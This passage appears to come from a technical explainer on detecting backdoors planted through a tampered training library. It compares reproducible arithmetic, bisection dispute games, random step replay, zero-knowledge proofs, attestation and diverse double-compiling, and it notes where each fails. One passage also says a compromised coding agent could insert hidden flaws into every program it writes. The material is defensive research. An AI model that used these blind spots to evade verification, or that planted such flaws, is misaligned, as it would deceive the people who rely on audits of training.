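C_ij = A_i1 B_1j + A_i2 B_2j + … + A_iK B_Kj

RepOps can compute many entries at once but always adds the terms of each entry from first to last. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used a later version of RepOps to train a language model from scratch and published a tool that lets anyone repeat any step on an ordinary computer.

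CertiSum makes the order irrelevant instead of fixing it. In its 4-bit format, every product in a sum is a whole number a_k b_k times a common unit. If

Σ |a_k b_k| < 2²⁴

and the numbers stay within the normal range, a standard 32-bit number can hold every partial sum without rounding, so every order gives the same total. In a training test, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the results of matrix products. CertiSum uses slower, exact code where it can't confirm this cheaply. Rhyner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got identical weights.

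| Method | What can change without changing the result | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's deterministic setting | Nothing, but repeated runs agree | 20–30% |
| RepOps in Arun and colleagues | The type of NVIDIA GPU | 67% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 |
| RepOps in *OPEN-1B* | Processor, NVIDIA GPU or Apple GPU | 420–580% |
| CertiSum | AMD or NVIDIA GPU, and how the GPUs share the work | 12–61% with larger inputs |

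The percentages use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

Most ways of getting identical results rely on running the same code, which is a drawback for someone who suspects the library. Two programs that round intermediate results match in every bit only if they add in the same order, and running the same code is the easiest way to ensure that. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical outputs by fixing the GPU type, the PyTorch version and the rest of the software. If that version of PyTorch contained a backdoor, it would affect both runs in the same way and the outputs would still match.

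Exact sums could avoid this because they have only one right answer. A second team could write its own kernels and expect the results to match bit for bit, as long as both teams agreed on details such as how to round exponentials. Rhyner and colleagues tested only their own implementation, so they have not shown that independently written kernels would match.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

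Suppose a client pays a company to train a model and later becomes suspicious. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor repeats the training. If the results differ, a judge with little computing power decides who is right.

During training, each side hashes the weights at regular intervals and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom level is computed from two hashes on the level below. The root, the single hash at the top, therefore depends on all the hashed weights. If the two sides' roots match, the audit ends.

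Take the clothing classifier, trained for five epochs, or 4,690 steps, with a hash after every step. Suppose the company tampered with step 3,000. Both sides agree on the starting weights and disagree on the final ones, so they compare the state halfway through and keep halving the part that contains the disagreement:

| Step compared | Hashes | The first difference is in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2,345 | Same | 2,346 to 4,690 |
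| 3,517 | Different | 2,346 to 3,517 |
| 2,931 | Same | 2,932 to 3,517 |
| 3,224 | Different | 2,932 to 3,224 |
| Seven more comparisons | | 3,000 to 3,001 |
| 3,000 | Different | 3,000 |

After twelve comparisons, the judge takes the weights from step 2,999, on which both sides agree, and repeats step 3,000. This requires processing 64 pictures instead of the 300,000 in the whole run. Doubling the length of the run would add only one comparison.

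The search works only if honest runs match, because otherwise it would find the first rounding difference. Srivastava and colleagues therefore do the arithmetic in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Two GPUs then nearly always get the same rounded value. The exceptions are values close to a rounding boundary, where a tiny difference changes the result, as when 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The company records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor copies its choice where needed.

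This produced identical models on all three types of GPU for the image network ResNet-50 and a small language model, GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The records for ResNet-50 took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about seven terabytes over its 100 epochs, although the auditor made only about 25 corrections per step.

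A dishonest company could falsify some of these records. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let it pick among a few nearly identical models, not plant a backdoor of its choice.

Verde narrows the dispute further, to one operator within the step. Each side hashes the inputs and outputs of every operator, including those in the backward pass. The referee finds the first operator on which the two sides disagree and recomputes only that one, using about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If one side's list contains an operator that doesn't belong in the client's model, such as one from the second forward pass of a blind backdoor, the referee can reject it without computing anything.

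Both schemes fail if the two sides use the same tampered library. Both sides then get the same weights and the same root, so there is no dispute and the search never starts. Srivastava and colleagues built their system entirely on PyTorch. Arun and colleagues promise a correct result if at least one company is honest, and they warn against companies whose faults are related, for instance because they share a data centre. Sharing a library also makes their faults related, and a company with a tampered copy of PyTorch doesn't count as honest under this promise, even if it didn't intend to cheat.

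RepOps can itself become the shared library. *OPEN-1B* describes it as proprietary, so outsiders who use it to repeat a step must trust code they may not be able to read. But the rule of adding numbers from first to last is simple enough that a checker could write a separate matrix multiplication in a few lines and use it to check randomly chosen operators, without waiting for a dispute.

### Checking steps at random

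Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check steps at random while training continues. Their system records a short fingerprint of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data at each step, and repeats about 1% of the steps. If someone tampers with k steps and the system repeats each step with probability p, the chance that it repeats none of the altered ones is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each step is independently selected for repetition with probability 0.01, the chance that none of 500 altered steps is selected is about 0.7%. For a model with two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which also repeats selected steps, reproduced all 2,100 tested steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

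Liu and Sharma designed their system to catch a trainer who secretly adds or removes data. It reruns each training step as compiled by JAX or PyTorch. If the library added a second task to the loss, the compiled step includes that task, so the rerun matches the original. A checker could expose the added task by compiling the same training script with a clean copy of the library and comparing the two compiled steps.

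### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and co-authors proposed in 2021, lets someone show that they did the work of training a model. The trainer saves the weights and batch numbers during training. A verifier repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

The original argument was that faking such a record would take as much computation as training the model, but this turned out to be wrong. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had made that argument, conclude in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

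Even a perfect version would not help against a tampered library, because the victim did train the model and the record is true. A verifier with the same tampered library would get the same results, and one with a clean library might accept a subtle change as rounding error.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every training step and proofs that certify only one property, such as the model reaching a stated loss on inputs an auditor chose. A proof about the loss would not expose a backdoor.

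Proofs of every step are more promising. The prover first commits to the data and weights, usually by publishing hashes. The rules of training become a system of equations. For the clothing classifier, one of them is

W_new = W_old − 0.001 · ∂L/∂W_old

where L is the agreed loss. If a tampered library used a different loss, the new weights would not satisfy the equation and the prover could not produce a valid proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states that its proof also fails if someone swaps in forbidden data, skips or reorders updates, or changes the training settings.

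Of these methods, only this one can detect the tampering even if everyone involved has the tampered PyTorch, but the equations must come from a source other than PyTorch. If a tool derives them from a graph that the library exported, they may include the backdoor. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, the training procedure is necessarily public because the proof or the verifier encodes it, so other people can at least read the equations.

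The proof also has to cover the random numbers. A proof that starts from committed weights doesn't show how they were chosen. In Goldwasser and colleagues' bank example, the dishonest company could prove that it had followed the agreed algorithm, and the model would still have a backdoor.

The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs of training is the computation they require. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) believed their system, *zkDL*, was the first to handle networks with millions of parameters. For ten million parameters, Liu and Sharma report that it takes less than a second per update, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds for the forward and backward passes.

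Kaizen, a later system that also compresses the proofs for many steps into one, takes 15 to 22 minutes, depending on the source, to prove one training step for an image network of the same size with a batch of 16 images. One pass through CIFAR-10 at that batch size has 3,125 steps, so proving it would take more than a month.

Arun and colleagues estimate that proving that a calculation was done correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. At that rate, the hardware that trained a model in a month would need more than 800 years to prove the training run. Proving fine-tuning takes less computation when only a small set of added weights changes, so recent work often starts with that case.

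### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on hardware instead of repeating the computation. A processor that supports it hashes the software loaded at launch and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote user can compare the measurement with the expected value before sending any data.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a machine with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, in which the processor signs a report about the virtual machine and each GPU signs its own. The GPU releases the keys for encrypted communication only after these reports pass verification. The GPU's report doesn't cover PyTorch, so any evidence about the library has to come from the processor's report. On the older H100, the GPU's report verifies the GPU's identity and firmware, according to *Confidential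 Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

If the tampered library was already in the software image when the checker computed the expected measurement, the reported measurement matches it and the check passes. The library is part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, and attestation identifies the library without showing that it behaves correctly. The launch measurement also doesn't change if someone installs a package after launch or a malicious package replaces a function in memory.

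Someone who has a clean image can still use attestation to check that a cloud provider is running that image unmodified. Attestation would also reveal edits that a colleague had made to the library before launch, provided that the measurement covers the installed Python packages. It depends on the manufacturer's keys staying secret, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU.

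### Diverse double-compiling

Repeating the work with a second tool has succeeded against Thompson's self-copying compiler backdoor. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes the method. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler and T a different compiler for the same language. Let X(s) be the program that compiler X produces from s.

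1. Check that A reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A.
2. Compile the source with the other compiler to get B = T(s). B's bytes differ from A's because T generates different machine code, but B should behave as s describes.
3. Use B to compile the source again, which gives C = B(s).
4. Compare C with A byte by byte.

If the compiler is deterministic and both A and B behave as s describes, they must produce the same program from the same source. A match shows that A contains nothing that isn't in s, unless T has the same hidden code. T can be slow, or even have its own backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect how T compiles this source.

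The method applies directly to the C++ compiler that builds PyTorch or TVM, but it doesn't work well for training. B and A do the same job even though their bytes differ, so the second compilation removes the harmless differences between the two compilers. Training has no such second stage, so two untampered libraries produce slightly different weights that stay different. A match also shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so it can't reveal a backdoor in PyTorch's own source code.

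### What a small team and a large laboratory can afford

A small team can start by running the untrained model through two libraries and comparing the loss. This takes minutes and is the quickest check that Tran and Dang recommend. They also suggest comparing how the two libraries format a few training examples.

To look for a backdoor, the team should also compare gradients, using checkpoints saved late in training in case an attack starts late. If an attack affects one batch in ten, 22 comparisons have a 90% chance of including an affected batch (1 − 0.9²²), assuming the attack code is also active during the test.

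JAX and PyTorch on the same NVIDIA GPU share some of NVIDIA's closed-source code, so the reference calculation should run on a CPU. Tran and Dang found that a complete second run takes about as much computation as the first. A team can do this for a model that trains on a laptop, but not if it has spent its whole budget on one run.

Frontier laboratories already have reasons to make training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic kernels for training and inference with minimal slowdown, which DeepSeek built largely for debugging and consistency. With such kernels, a laboratory could repeat a random 1% of its training steps with about 1% more computation, plus the overhead of saving the states. Repeating a whole run would double the computation, and a slowdown like that of *OPEN-1B* would add even more.

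Repeating a step exposes a tampered library only if the second calculation uses different code. AI agents may make that code much easier to write. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), agents build a training framework that first reproduces reference values exactly, then they make the code faster. Wen and colleagues note that those values come from a framework the agents assume is trustworthy. If an attack was active when someone recorded the values, the agents would have to copy its effects or report a mismatch they couldn't explain.

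The agents are also a new dependency. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a compromised model could put the same hidden flaw into every program it writes, much like Thompson's compiler. A laboratory that used one model to write both sets of kernels, or gave one employee write access to both, could end up with the same backdoor in each.
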